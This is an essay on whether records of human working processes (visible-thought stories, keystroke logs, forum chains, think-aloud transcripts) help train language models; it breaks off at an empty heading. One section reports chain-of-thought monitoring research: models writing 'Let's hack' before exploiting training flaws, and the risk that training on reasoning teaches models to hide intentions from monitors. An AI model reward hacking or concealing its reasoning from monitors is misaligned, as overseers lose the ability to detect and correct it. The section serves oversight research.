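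The prizes were $20,000 for each of the first 10 acceptable runs and $1 million for the next 100. MIRI hoped the money would attract somebody able to build an organisation around the work. One reader pointed out that models of the time could handle only about 2,000 tokens at once, a small fraction of a run, and recommended many short runs by many authors. MIRI answered that long stories were easier to write per step, but agreed to pay for shorter ones in proportion. Another reader calculated that the million-dollar prize came to about 3.3 cents a word, well below what most fiction magazines paid.

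By 19 January 2022, MIRI had accepted a first partial run of 266 steps, which earned its writers $5,320 at $20 a step. In March 2023, MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes for new runs and set the rate at $10 a step. To get a contract, new writers had to submit six to eight steps and an outline for $100, then five more steps for $50.

MIRI's announcement gives the project's closing date as 31 May 2024, while its guide gives 31 May 2023. The earlier date is almost certainly a mistake, because the guide also has a notice from October 2023 suspending the recruitment of writers, and MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) presents the closure as news. According to the newsletter, MIRI had got neither the dataset nor the organisation it hoped for, and a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 was not necessarily useful more than two years later.

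The newsletter mentions no trained model and gives no count of completed runs. MIRI published a sample and the partial run, but there seems to be no public dataset from the project and no published test of its hypothesis. The failure suggests that commissioning thoughts in bulk is hard, but it provides little evidence about whether training on them would work.

### Thoughts that explain nothing

The most serious objection to the project appeared in the replies to its announcement. A model might predict the thoughts by one mechanism and the story by another, and then readers would learn nothing from the thoughts about how it wrote the story. It could learn from fantasy novels that a companion's worried guess is a good response to a distant shout, and separately learn from MIRI's data what a dungeon master's notes look like. The notes would fit the story, so a reader would naturally take them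 as an explanation of how the model wrote it.

Another reader replied that the order matters. A passage can depend on thoughts that come before it, but any that come afterwards can only rationalise it. MIRI's design put the main thoughts first and supplied them to the mode that wrote the prompt. Training would also push that mode to use them, because it would often predict the next prompt badly if it didn't use the note about Morven.

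This reply is partly right, since it shows how thoughts could affect the story, and editing a thought would test whether they did. But a thought can affect the story without fully explaining it. In the terms Jia and colleagues use for faithfulness, MIRI's test could show that the thoughts are necessary but not that they are complete. MIRI didn't ask for complete thoughts. In one example in the guide, the dungeon master decides in the thoughts that a magical creature will appear in the forest, but the creature becomes a centaur only in the prompt. A model trained on such data would learn that some decisions never appear in the thoughts.

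Another danger was that writers would invent the thoughts afterwards. To guard against this, the two people who wrote MIRI's sample took turns, so that the same person never wrote both the thoughts and the prompt that followed. If the thoughts left out something important, the other writer noticed immediately. This is a clever way to make the thoughts useful, but it means that they are closer to instructions from one writer to another than to a record of what the prompt's writer was thinking.

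### Making the steps do the work

Ought's answer to this objection is to build the system so that its conclusion has to come from the visible steps. Its researchers wanted reasoning that people can read, that leaves out nothing important and that causes the conclusion. To enforce this, they planned to give each step only the information it needs.

In the iron example, one component would receive the methods of a single study and assess its risk of bias. Another would write the summary from extracts of the studies that passed. If the summariser never receives the survey of tablet users, that survey can't influence the summary. An inspector can check what each component received. In *AMA Ought*, an online question-and-answer session, a participant pointed to Selection-Inference as related work. That method selects relevant facts in one step and draws a conclusion from them in the next, without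 training the whole chain for the final result.

This approach requires tasks that people can divide into parts that make sense alone. That can be hard. An experienced researcher, for example, may distrust a paper because of many small signs that mean little separately. Developers must also resist training the parts together, because the answers of a component that judges bias might then come to encode something other than bias. Finally, the results must be about as good as those of an ordinary model, or few people will use the system.

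Each component is still a neural network, so the summariser could ignore the extracts and repeat what it learned about iron in pre-training. A tester could reverse the findings in the extracts and see whether the summary changed, much as MIRI planned to edit thoughts. Dividing the work into steps makes such tests easier to design and leaves fewer places where hidden reasoning can occur, but it doesn't eliminate all of them.

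Even complete visible reasoning would not reveal harms that the planner never considered. If an AI designs a factory without thinking about the river beside it, its reasoning will contain no suspicious thought for an overseer to find, so the overseer has to predict the pollution independently.

### Visible reasoning arrived by another route

Today's models learned to write out their thoughts mainly through outcome rewards, as DeepSeek-R1 did, rather than from annotated stories or Ought's small components. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that a chain of thought may not perfectly reflect a model's internal computation, but finds evidence that the two are often meaningfully related.

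Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, apply the case for visible reasoning to models that write out a chain of thought. They propose automated monitors that read this reasoning and flag signs of bad intent. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

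Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring might work. A model may tend to think out loud even when it doesn't need to, though it could lose this habit. On hard enough tasks, it may also need to think out loud, which gives a new reply to the objection that the thoughts play no part in producing its answer.

The argument for necessity comes from the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. Information passes upward through a fixed number of layers before each token, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as text. As a simplified example, suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and every step needs the previous result. To do 600 steps, the model has to pass a result through its own text at least nine times. The text then carries part of the computation even if nobody divided the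 task into components.

This guarantees less than Ought wanted. The text must contain something the model uses, but other relevant reasoning can stay inside the network, and a harmful act may not need long reasoning. The text also may not mean what it appears to mean. Korbak and colleagues expect people to be able to read it because pre-training on human language makes models tend to use words as people do, but they warn that much more training on outcomes could erode this tendency. Human writing therefore matters for oversight as well as performance, but ordinary finished text already teaches a model English, so this argument doesn't show a special need for drafts or spoken thoughts.

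The newer argument also conflicts with Ought's about what to do with visible steps. Ought wanted people to supervise them, and Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that rewarding steps people endorse makes reasoning easier to interpret. Korbak and colleagues warn that scoring the reasoning directly could teach a model to hide things a monitor would otherwise find. When training rewards only the final answer, it puts little pressure on the model to make its reasoning look innocent, so the reasoning may reveal things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. They say process supervision could still be justified if it makes models much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

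A commenter on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* doubted that a firm rule against training on the chain of thought would last. Developers had quickly abandoned an earlier reluctance to optimise for outcomes, and the commenter expected them to abandon this rule as soon as breaking it became useful enough.

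## Which process records exist and how they were collected

If finished text leaves out something that models need, developers who want to get it from real people need a great many records of them at work. The largest collections consist of versions that somebody chose to save or run. Collections that record what happens between those versions are much smaller, and most come from short tasks that researchers assigned.

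### Saved versions, keystrokes and speech

Wikipedia publishes every saved version of its articles, and the English edition alone passed a billion edits in 2021. GitHub holds a similar history for software in the form of commits, which are sets of changes saved with a short explanation. CommitPack, a public dataset from 2023, contains four terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages. These histories are large enough to matter in pre-training, but they can leave out intermediate work, because a Wikipedia editor can spend an afternoon on a paragraph and save it once, and a programmer can merge a day of failed attempts into one commit before sharing it.

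Scientific papers have shorter public histories. The preprint server arXiv keeps each version that authors post, and the dataset arXivEdits (2022) matches the sentences of 751 papers across their versions. Casimir (2024) does something similar for about 15,600 articles and adds their peer reviews. Le and colleagues object that such datasets compare versions of already complete manuscripts. A second version may show that the authors corrected a table, but there is no record of the months of work before the first version.

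Researchers have mostly used short writing tasks to record how a text develops from the start. A 2023 competition on the data-science site Kaggle used about 5,000 keystroke logs from people who had half an hour to write an argumentative essay. Another 2023 study, which Le and colleagues built on, logged 30-minute sessions in which people wrote research plans.

Spoken thoughts are harder to collect because they need transcribing. In one recent study, 640 people thought aloud while playing the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. In other recordings, people talk about mathematics but don't think aloud. *CROWDMATH* (Muckatira, Geneson and colleagues, 2026) mentions transcripts of school lessons and a set of tutoring dialogues in which a human teacher helps a language model that plays the student. MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project added only a sample and one partial run.

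| Dataset | Year | Record | People | Size | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia histories | Since 2001 | Every saved version | Volunteer editors | Over 1 billion edits in English | Work between saves |
| CommitPack | 2023 | Code before and after each commit, with the programmer's message | GitHub users | 4 terabytes | Attempts that nobody committed |
| arXivEdits | 2022 | Posted versions of papers | Researchers | 751 papers | Everything before the first posting |
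| Casimir | 2024 | Versions of articles, with peer reviews | Researchers | About 15,600 articles | Everything before submission |
| Pencil Code traces | 2025 | The program at each run | Mostly students | 3.8 million traces | Typing between runs |
| Kaggle essay logs | 2023 | Key presses and their timing | Writers with a 30-minute limit | About 5,000 essays | The words, because the organisers masked the letters |
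| Logs of abstract editing | 2026 | Edits to abstracts | Researchers | 869 logs, 236,033 edits | The writing of the rest of the paper |
| ScholaWrite | 2025 | Edits, with labels for intention | 10 graduate students | 61,504 actions, 5 papers | Work outside the editor |
| Game of 24 recordings | 2025 | Spoken thoughts | Study participants | 640 people | Any task longer than a small puzzle |
| CrowdMath | 2026 | Forum posts, with labels for their role | School pupils, undergraduates and mentors | 164 chains of posts | Most dead ends |

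ScholaWrite and CrowdMath come closest to what the first view asks for, because they follow people through real research over weeks or months.

### ScholaWrite

The ten writers in ScholaWrite were computer science students at an American university who were preparing papers for AI conferences. They worked in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents, between November 2023 and February 2024. Each attended a consent meeting, installed a browser extension and listed the Overleaf projects they were willing to share. The researchers paid $100 in gift cards per project.

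The extension worked in three steps:

1. When the writer released a key, it read the text visible in the editor.
2. It compared that text with the previous copy and worked out the differences.
3. It sent the differences to a university server with the time, the file name and a code for the writer. The system dropped anything from a project that was not on the writer's list.

Le and colleagues call their data keystroke data, but it does not list every key press separately. For example, one recorded action both corrects "expct" to "aspect" and deletes a stray "a" three words later. The public dataset has 61,504 actions for about 119,000 added words, or roughly one action for every two words. Typing all the added words would take around 700,000 key presses, though the writers may have pasted some of the text.

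Co-authors are also largely missing from the records. In four of the five projects, only one of the three or four authors took part, and in the fifth, nine of 18 did. If a student planned a section on a whiteboard or drafted it in another program, the extension recorded nothing until the text reached Overleaf.

Two members of the research team then labelled each action with one of 15 intentions, in three groups:

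| Group | Share of actions | Most common intention | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9.7% | Generating ideas (7.0%) | Noting a paragraph's main point in a hidden comment |
| Implementation | 65.0% | Producing text (57.4%) | Writing the next sentence |
| Revision | 25.4% | Improving clarity (11.5%) | Replacing "one of the several textual styles" with "one aspect of text" |

The two labellers' agreement on a sample of 1,000 actions was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. That is reasonable for such a fine-grained scheme, but the labels are still an outsider's reading of each edit, since the writers didn't say what they intended. Planning is labelled only if it is visible in the file. The rules also treat everything a writer does before completing a sentence as producing text, even repeatedly deleting it and starting again. A model trained on the labels therefore can't distinguish a sentence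 that came easily from one that took five attempts, although the difference is still visible in the underlying edits.

In these data, the writers mixed planning, writing and revising instead of finishing one before starting the next. They had three or more intentions in 57% of working sessions. The number of periods spent working on clarity rose from 43 in the first third of the projects to 99 in the last third, but the writers were still generating ideas near the end, though less often and for longer at a time.

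### What models learned from ScholaWrite

Le and colleagues first tested whether a model could predict from a text what the writer would do next. They fine-tuned three models on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They scored the models with weighted F1, which combines how often a model is right when it predicts an intention with how many of the actual cases of that intention it finds, and gives common intentions more weight.

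| Model | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (a small, older model) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.08 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | Not tested |

A program that always predicts "producing text" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.42, if the test data have the same mix of intentions as the whole dataset. Producing text makes up 57.4% of all actions, so the program would be right 57.4% of the time and find every case. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.574 / 1.574, or 0.73, for that intention and zero for the other 14, which gives a weighted score of 0.574 × 0.73. GPT-5 did no better than this constant guess. The two small models trained on ScholaWrite clearly did better, but Llama learned almost nothing from the same data.

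The second test gave Llama a text and an intention and asked for the text after the writer's next action. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between Llama's output and the writer's actual text from 0.64 to 0.98. This gain is less impressive than it looks because one action usually changes only a word or two, so a model can score very highly by copying its input almost unchanged.

In the third test, Llama revised the abstract of a prize-winning paper by itself. It chose an intention, revised the text to match, and repeated these two steps 100 times. The researchers ran this test on four abstracts and compared the fine-tuned model with the original.

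| Measure | Original Llama | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Different intentions used, out of 15 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Revisions that matched the chosen intention, out of 100 | 38.4 | 16.2 |
| Human judges, out of 3, who favoured it on fluency, coherence and similarity to human writing | 3 | 0 |

The fine-tuned model moved between planning, writing and revising much as the students had, whereas the original model tended to stay in one stage. But its prose got worse, and one abstract included the phrase "teachpreviously trained to a load". The model had not learned what makes a revision an improvement. The data record what the students changed, but not whether the changes were good.

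Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on five papers is a weak test of what process records could do. More data might change the result, but much more would be hard to get. The ten students added about 155,000 tokens of text, and the Olmo team's continued pre-training used about 650,000 times as many. Recording the earlier text with each edit would lengthen the dataset mostly by repeating the same words. Supervised fine-tuning, however, can start from a few thousand examples, as DeepSeek's did, and a determined university group could collect that many records of short tasks.

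### CrowdMath

CrowdMath, published in June 2026, draws on a programme that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the website Art of Problem Solving have run since 2016. The Polymath projects inspired the programme. Each year, mentors post a few unsolved problems, mostly in combinatorics and the study of networks, and school pupils and undergraduates from around the world work on them in a public forum. The discussions have led to papers in mathematical journals, so they record real discoveries, though by beginners.

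Muckatira and colleagues had mathematical experts read the forum in two passes. The experts first identified every new result that somebody proved. They then labelled the posts that had contributed to each result, for example as partial progress, a question, an answer, a faulty proof or the discovery of an error. A program then collected the posts for each result, in order, into a "progress chain".

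One chain is about finding the largest hypercube that a network of metric dimension k can contain. A hypercube is the network formed by the corners and edges of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional equivalent. A network's metric dimension is the smallest number of landmarks needed to tell all its points apart by their distances from those landmarks.

| Label | Content of the post |
|---|---|
| Start | Offers a hint from a published theorem: 2ⁿ < (n + 1)ᵏ |
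| Progress | Asks whether n grows in proportion to k log k, and how to prove it |
| Proof | Shows that n is at most 3k log₂ k, and that about ½k log₂ k is possible |
| Question | Asks which construction gives the second bound |
| Answer | Explains where it comes from and cites a paper from 1966 |

The hint works because any two corners of the hypercube are at most n steps apart, so a corner's distance from a given landmark can take at most n + 1 values. With k landmarks there are at most (n + 1)ᵏ combinations of distances, and each of the 2ⁿ corners needs a different one. A finished paper would present the two bounds and the reasons for them. The chain also shows that somebody guessed the form of the answer before anyone had posted a proof, and that a participant could accept the second bound without knowing where it came from.

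The dataset has 164 chains, 88 of which led to results in 12 published papers. The average chain has 2.7 posts, and the longest has 25. In 81 chains, someone proves the result outright in a single post, which is closer to finished text than to a record of a search.

Mistakes are rarer in the chains than supporters of the first view would want. Only 16 chains include a faulty proof, and 16 include somebody finding an error. Muckatira and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because a chain keeps only posts that contributed to a completed result and leaves out abandoned ideas. The experts labelled 298 posts from 2024, but that year produced only five chains. The longest chain in the dataset has 25 posts, so those five can hold at most 125, which suggests how much the method leaves out. The full discussions remain on the public forum, so somebody could build a dataset of the dead ends,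 but they would need a different way to decide where each attempt begins and ends.

### How well models follow a mathematical discussion

Muckatira and colleagues used CrowdMath to test six existing models and did not train any on it. In one test, a model read the start of a discussion and picked the real next post from four options. The models were right 83% to 88% of the time. But the three wrong options came from other discussions, so the topic was often enough to identify the real one. A program that counted shared words and gave rare ones more weight was right 56% of the time.

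The models made 71 errors in total on this test. In about 27 of these (38%), a model rejected the real post because it changed direction, for instance by opening a new subproblem or bringing in an outside paper. This fits the view that finished text hides the search for a solution, since published proofs seldom change direction. However, the number of errors is small, and the explanations come from the models themselves.

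In the other test, the models had to classify each post as completing a result, making partial progress, containing a faulty proof or pointing out an error. The best accuracy was 39%, while always answering "result" would have scored 60%. The models were usually too strict, and often classified completed results as partial progress. In 30% of those cases, the reason given was that the post hadn't solved the original problem, although the definition of a result required only a new finding that stood by itself. In another 17%, the reason was the post's informal style.

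Some of the low score therefore reflects a disagreement about what counts as a result. But the models also reported mistakes in posts whose results later appeared in journals, and those reports can't all have been right. A model that learned what a proof looks like from polished papers might well reject a correct argument in a casual forum post. The test can't confirm this explanation because it didn't include a model trained on forum discussions for comparison.

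### PRM800K and other marked steps

Lightman and colleagues released a "process" dataset, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 math problems. It has 13 times as many labels as ScholaWrite has actions.

A language model wrote all the steps in PRM800K and people only labelled them, so it is not a process record. It doesn't show how the labellers or anyone else would have tackled the problems, including which wrong approaches people are drawn to, how long they persist with them, or what makes them stop.

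Some similar datasets involve even less human work. Muckatira and colleagues note that developers can generate the step labels automatically, in which case no one may have read the solutions. Such data can be very useful for training a process reward model, and it costs far less to collect than following students for months. But the size of these datasets doesn't show how many records of human work exist.

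CrowdMath contains something like human marking. When a participant finds an error in an earlier post, the dataset links the correction to that post. But here a person made the error while trying to solve the problem, and the correction became part of the work.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

A large company can record far more people than a university can. On 21 April 2026, Meta told staff that it was installing software on its US employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots, in a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), based on memos seen by Reuters, describes the purpose as improving AI models where they struggle to use computers as people do, such as when choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

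This is narrower than recording how people think. A log of somebody filling in an expenses form could teach a model where to click, which a finished form doesn't show, but it would teach the model little about how an engineer decides that a design won't work. Meta did have larger ambitions for its data collection. Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, told staff that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) should eventually do most of the work while people direct and correct them, and that the agents should learn from the times people had to step in.

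Meta recorded employees' work on hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and the messaging service Slack, according to an analysis by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster. US staff could not opt out. Meta promised not to use the data to assess anyone's performance and said it had safeguards for sensitive content, but it did not explain what data they would exclude.

Many employees objected. Business Standard reports that they worried the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that some feared they were training their own replacements. The second fear had a basis, since Meta was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce from 20 May. By June, more than 1,500 people had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for a full exemption, but The Next Web's *Meta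 will let employees stop being tracked* notes that the memo gave no criteria for approving one. The petitioners said this was not enough, and their number later passed 1,800.

Meta paused the programme because databases of the recordings were open to anyone inside the company. According to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*, Meta discovered the problem on 18 June and responded within four hours, but the first fix failed. It announced the pause on 22 June. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). Allwork.Space's *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026) also lists tax and medical information. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly looked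 at the data.

In mid-September the programme was still suspended, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the recordings went into Meta's AI training pipeline. According to Business Standard, Meta still hadn't explained by September how it had used the data or whether it had trained any model on them. So the largest known attempt to collect process records from office work has produced no public dataset and no published evidence that the records help.

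### Consent and confidential content

In ScholaWrite, students chose which projects to share, and the system discarded everything else. Meta required employees to accept recording by default, though from June they could pause it for half an hour. Pausing protects only private information that employees can anticipate, such as a tax form they are about to open. It doesn't help when a colleague unexpectedly mentions an illness in a chat.

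Recording one person's screen also captures other people's words, including those of customers and friends who never agreed to be recorded. Even an entirely voluntary programme at Meta would not have had the consent of everyone whose messages it captured. ScholaWrite has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its extension read whatever text was visible in the editor, and some of that text may have come from co-authors who were not taking part.

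Agreement also means less when an employer asks for it. According to RTÉ's analysis, the balance of power favours the employer. A student who declined to join ScholaWrite missed out on a share of a gift card, while an employee who refuses during a round of layoffs may reasonably worry about losing a job. If Meta makes the programme optional, it will need to convince staff that nobody will hold a refusal against them.

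CrowdMath did not ask for individual consent, because the discussions were already public. An ethics board judged the study exempt from full review. This is common for research on public posts, but a teenager who joined a mathematics forum in 2016 could hardly have expected their posts to be used to test language models ten years later.

Asking writers for consent limits how much data researchers can get. Le and colleagues think the prospect of having every edit recorded may have discouraged people from joining their study. It may also affect who joins, since writers who are embarrassed by messy drafts seem more likely to refuse, and their records might be the most informative.

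### Why a keystroke log is hard to anonymise

The author of a finished document has usually done a kind of privacy check by deciding what to leave in. A keystroke log also contains what the author took out. If somebody types an angry sentence about a colleague in an email and deletes it before sending, the log still contains the sentence, the time and the pause before the deletion.

Removing names from a keystroke log is harder than removing them from finished text. If a writer types "Jphn", deletes three letters and types "ohn", a program that searches the log for "John" won't find it, but anyone who replays the keystrokes will see the name. The program can replay them too, but then it has to check every intermediate version of the text, and ScholaWrite has more than 60,000 of these for five papers. Passwords are worse because a good one looks like a random string, and many websites display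 it only as dots, so the log may hold the only readable copy.

The ScholaWrite team replaced the writers' names with numbers and removed contact details, affiliations and other identifying text. But all five projects became public preprints, so if the log contains a distinctive sentence from the final version, a web search could lead to the paper and its authors. For four of the projects, that would narrow the writer down to three or four people. CrowdMath scrambles usernames and omits exact times, but Muckatira and colleagues warn that contributors could still be identified because the original posts remain online.

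Keystroke timing can identify people even when the text itself is removed. Typists differ in how long they hold each key and how quickly they move between pairs of letters, and some security systems use this rhythm to recognise a user. Rounding the times would make recognition harder, but it would also make it harder to measure the short pauses that researchers use to study how people write.

The organisers of the Kaggle competition took the safest course and replaced every letter and digit in the logs with "q". The logs still show when each writer paused, how much they deleted and where in the essay they went back to change something. Contestants could predict the essays' scores fairly well from this information. A language model trained on these logs would learn that a writer stopped for nine seconds and replaced "qqqqq" with "qqqqqqq", but not which words these were or why the second might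 be better.

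## Whether a record shows how a person thought

If people partly invent the thoughts they report, a model trained on those reports will learn how people explain their work, which may differ from how they do it. Psychologists have argued over such reports for about a century, and the modern dispute began with two papers, from 1977 and 1980.

### Which thoughts people can voice

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) makes the case for trusting spoken thoughts, starting from a simple model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to. Long-term memory holds far more, but people have to retrieve its contents before they can report them. So people can voice what they are attending to now, but they can report an earlier thought only if they stored it and can retrieve it.

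An adult who adds 3 and 4 recalls the 7 directly and has no steps to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer, and intermediate results, such as the carried 3 and the partial product 315, pass through short-term memory before the person reaches 765. A person thinking aloud can report these results, but not how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35.

With practice, people stop attending to intermediate results, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. Ericsson and Simon mention such gaps in the reports of chess grandmasters. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train models on experts' spoken thoughts, because a recording of a mathematician may not capture the "nose" for a bad idea that Gowers finds missing in models.

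Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of reporting and predict a different effect on the task for each:

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | "Carry the three" | None |
| 2 | Puts a wordless thought into words | Describing a move in a sliding-tile puzzle | Slower work, but much the same thinking |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | Possibly different thinking |

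The experiments they review mostly fit their account. In a 1973 experiment, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters. They solved about as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In a 1962 experiment, people had to give a reason for each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Those people found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons, which suggests that explaining had made them plan.

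The timing of a report matters because short-term memory lasts only seconds. Someone who reports straight after a short task can still recall some of their thoughts, but someone asked "How did you do these?" after 50 problems may have to work out what they probably did. In a 1937 study of block puzzles, people sometimes felt that a solution had come from nowhere, but what they had said aloud beforehand showed the steps that led to it.

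Even a good transcript has gaps. People tend to fall silent when a task becomes demanding, so the transcript may contain the least about the hardest thinking. Ericsson and Simon therefore draw no conclusion from what a person leaves out, though they treat what the person says as fairly reliable evidence.

### Explanations that people make up

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, choices and solutions. One of their main examples is an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931.

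Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and people soon found easy solutions, such as lengthening one cord. After each solution, Maier asked for a different one. Most people missed one solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

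When someone had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked around the room and casually set a cord in motion. People who solved the problem after this hint typically did so within 45 seconds. Maier then asked how they had got the idea. One said it had just dawned on them, and a psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

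Maier also showed some people a second hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found useless. Everyone who saw it before the real hint said the useless one had helped and the real one had not.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their behaviour often pick a cause that seems plausible instead of consulting a memory of what happened. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

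Another study compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a job application, rated the applicant on four qualities, and said how details such as a spilled cup of coffee had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect the ratings. The two groups' answers were closely correlated (0.77 to 0.99). Both groups were accurate about ratings of intelligence, but participants' reports about the other three qualities were almost unrelated to the actual effects. Critics later objected to the statistics and found signs of self-knowledge when they reanalysed the data.

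If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's explanations of why they did something would add little to a model's training. An outsider can produce the same explanations from common beliefs about why people do things, and finished text is full of those beliefs.

### How far the two papers conflict

The papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that these are exactly the contents of short-term memory. Neither side expects people to observe how they retrieve a fact or recognise a face. They still disagree about whether people are at all aware of a process while it is going on.

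The two sides also rely on different evidence. Most of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson cite asked people afterwards why they had done something. Some of the questions, such as why a person had accepted more electric shock than average, could not be answered from memory. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their own studies do not rule out accurate reports, for instance if a researcher interrupted people in the middle of a thought.

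Ericsson and Simon also reread Maier's results. People who described the solution as arriving in a single step did not mention the hint, while everyone who described more than one step did. Perhaps the moving cord triggered the idea so fast that some people had forgotten the cord by the time Maier asked. This would explain why they left out the real hint. It does not by itself explain why others credited the useless one, but Ericsson and Simon accept that people fill gaps in memory by inference.

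The two papers support the same precaution for training data. A mathematician should say what she is trying while she tries it, because if she is asked the next day where the key idea came from, she may give a plausible story rather than an accurate one.

### Whether talking changes the thinking

An accurate transcript could still mislead if people think differently when they talk. In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best published a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked in silence. Simply thinking aloud had an average effect on performance of r = −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. All kinds of reporting tended to slow people down. These results match the predictions from 1980, though Ericsson, one of the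 theory's originators, helped to test it.

An average effect near zero can also result from effects that cancel out. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. In one, the students had to choose the gamble with the higher expected payoff, such as a 54% chance of $4.30 over a 32% chance of $6.90, a difference of about 11 cents. Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and made no significant difference on anagrams or visual patterns. The average effect over all four tasks was not significant.

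Ericsson and Simon could explain the loss on the addition task, since they had warned in a 1984 book that talking could disrupt tasks that fill short-term memory. Their theory gave no reason to expect the gain on gambles. Each figure came from only six students, so its exact size means little, but Russo and colleagues reasonably concluded that researchers should test for interference rather than rely on theory. They also collected accounts immediately after each problem. In all four tasks, these accounts showed substantial forgetting or invention compared with what people had said while working.

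### The Game of 24

Older think-aloud studies often had only a few participants, because researchers had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated both jobs. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply or divide four numbers to make 24. Another 60 played without being asked to talk. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

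Getting people to talk was hard, even though software prompted anyone who was too quiet. Of 6,400 recordings, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the task. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained.

A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a search graph, a diagram in which each point is the set of numbers still available and each arrow is an operation. An arrow can also run backwards from 24 to a subgoal, a set of numbers that would make 24 easy to reach. The table shows an invented example that starts with 3, 4, 5 and 9.

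| Spoken words | Entry in the graph |
|---|---|
| "Nine plus five is fourteen." | {3, 4, 5, 9} → {3, 4, 14} |
| "Plus four, eighteen. Plus three, twenty-one." | {3, 4, 14} → {3, 18} → {21}, a dead end |
| "Too small. I have to multiply something." | None |
| "Three eights are twenty-four. Can I make eight?" | Subgoal {3, 8} |
| "Nine minus five is four, plus four. Yes!" | {3, 4, 5, 9} → {3, 4, 4} → {3, 8} → {24} |

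The finished text would be (9 − 5 + 4) × 3 = 24. The graph adds the failed attempt and the subgoal, but it cannot represent the third remark, which explains why the player changed direction. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Only a model trained on the transcript would be exposed to the remark.

To check the coding, two of the researchers made their own graphs for 50 recordings. They measured disagreement by how many changes it would take to turn one graph into another, adjusted for the graphs' size. All seven language models they tested agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other, though for the best models the ranges overlapped considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and coded the whole dataset in under two hours for $74. At their pace, the researchers would have needed about 816 hours.

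Players who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, and silent players solved 53% of the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those who thought aloud also took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, so talking doesn't seem to have changed the players' basic approach.

The graphs showed that players tended to try the same short sequences of operations as one another, far more than a program that chose at random. They used addition most and division least. They solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never mentioned dividing in a way that the software detected. By Ericsson and Simon's own standard, this silence is weak evidence that they never tried it, but the low success rate makes that plausible.

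Players rarely worked backwards, setting a subgoal in 9% of recordings. They succeeded in 65% of attempts with one subgoal and 53% of attempts with none. This pattern was weaker or not significant when two other language models, which made more errors, coded the same transcripts. The raw speech may be good evidence of what people thought, but a finding about it also depends on the language model that coded it.

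### Keystrokes and pauses

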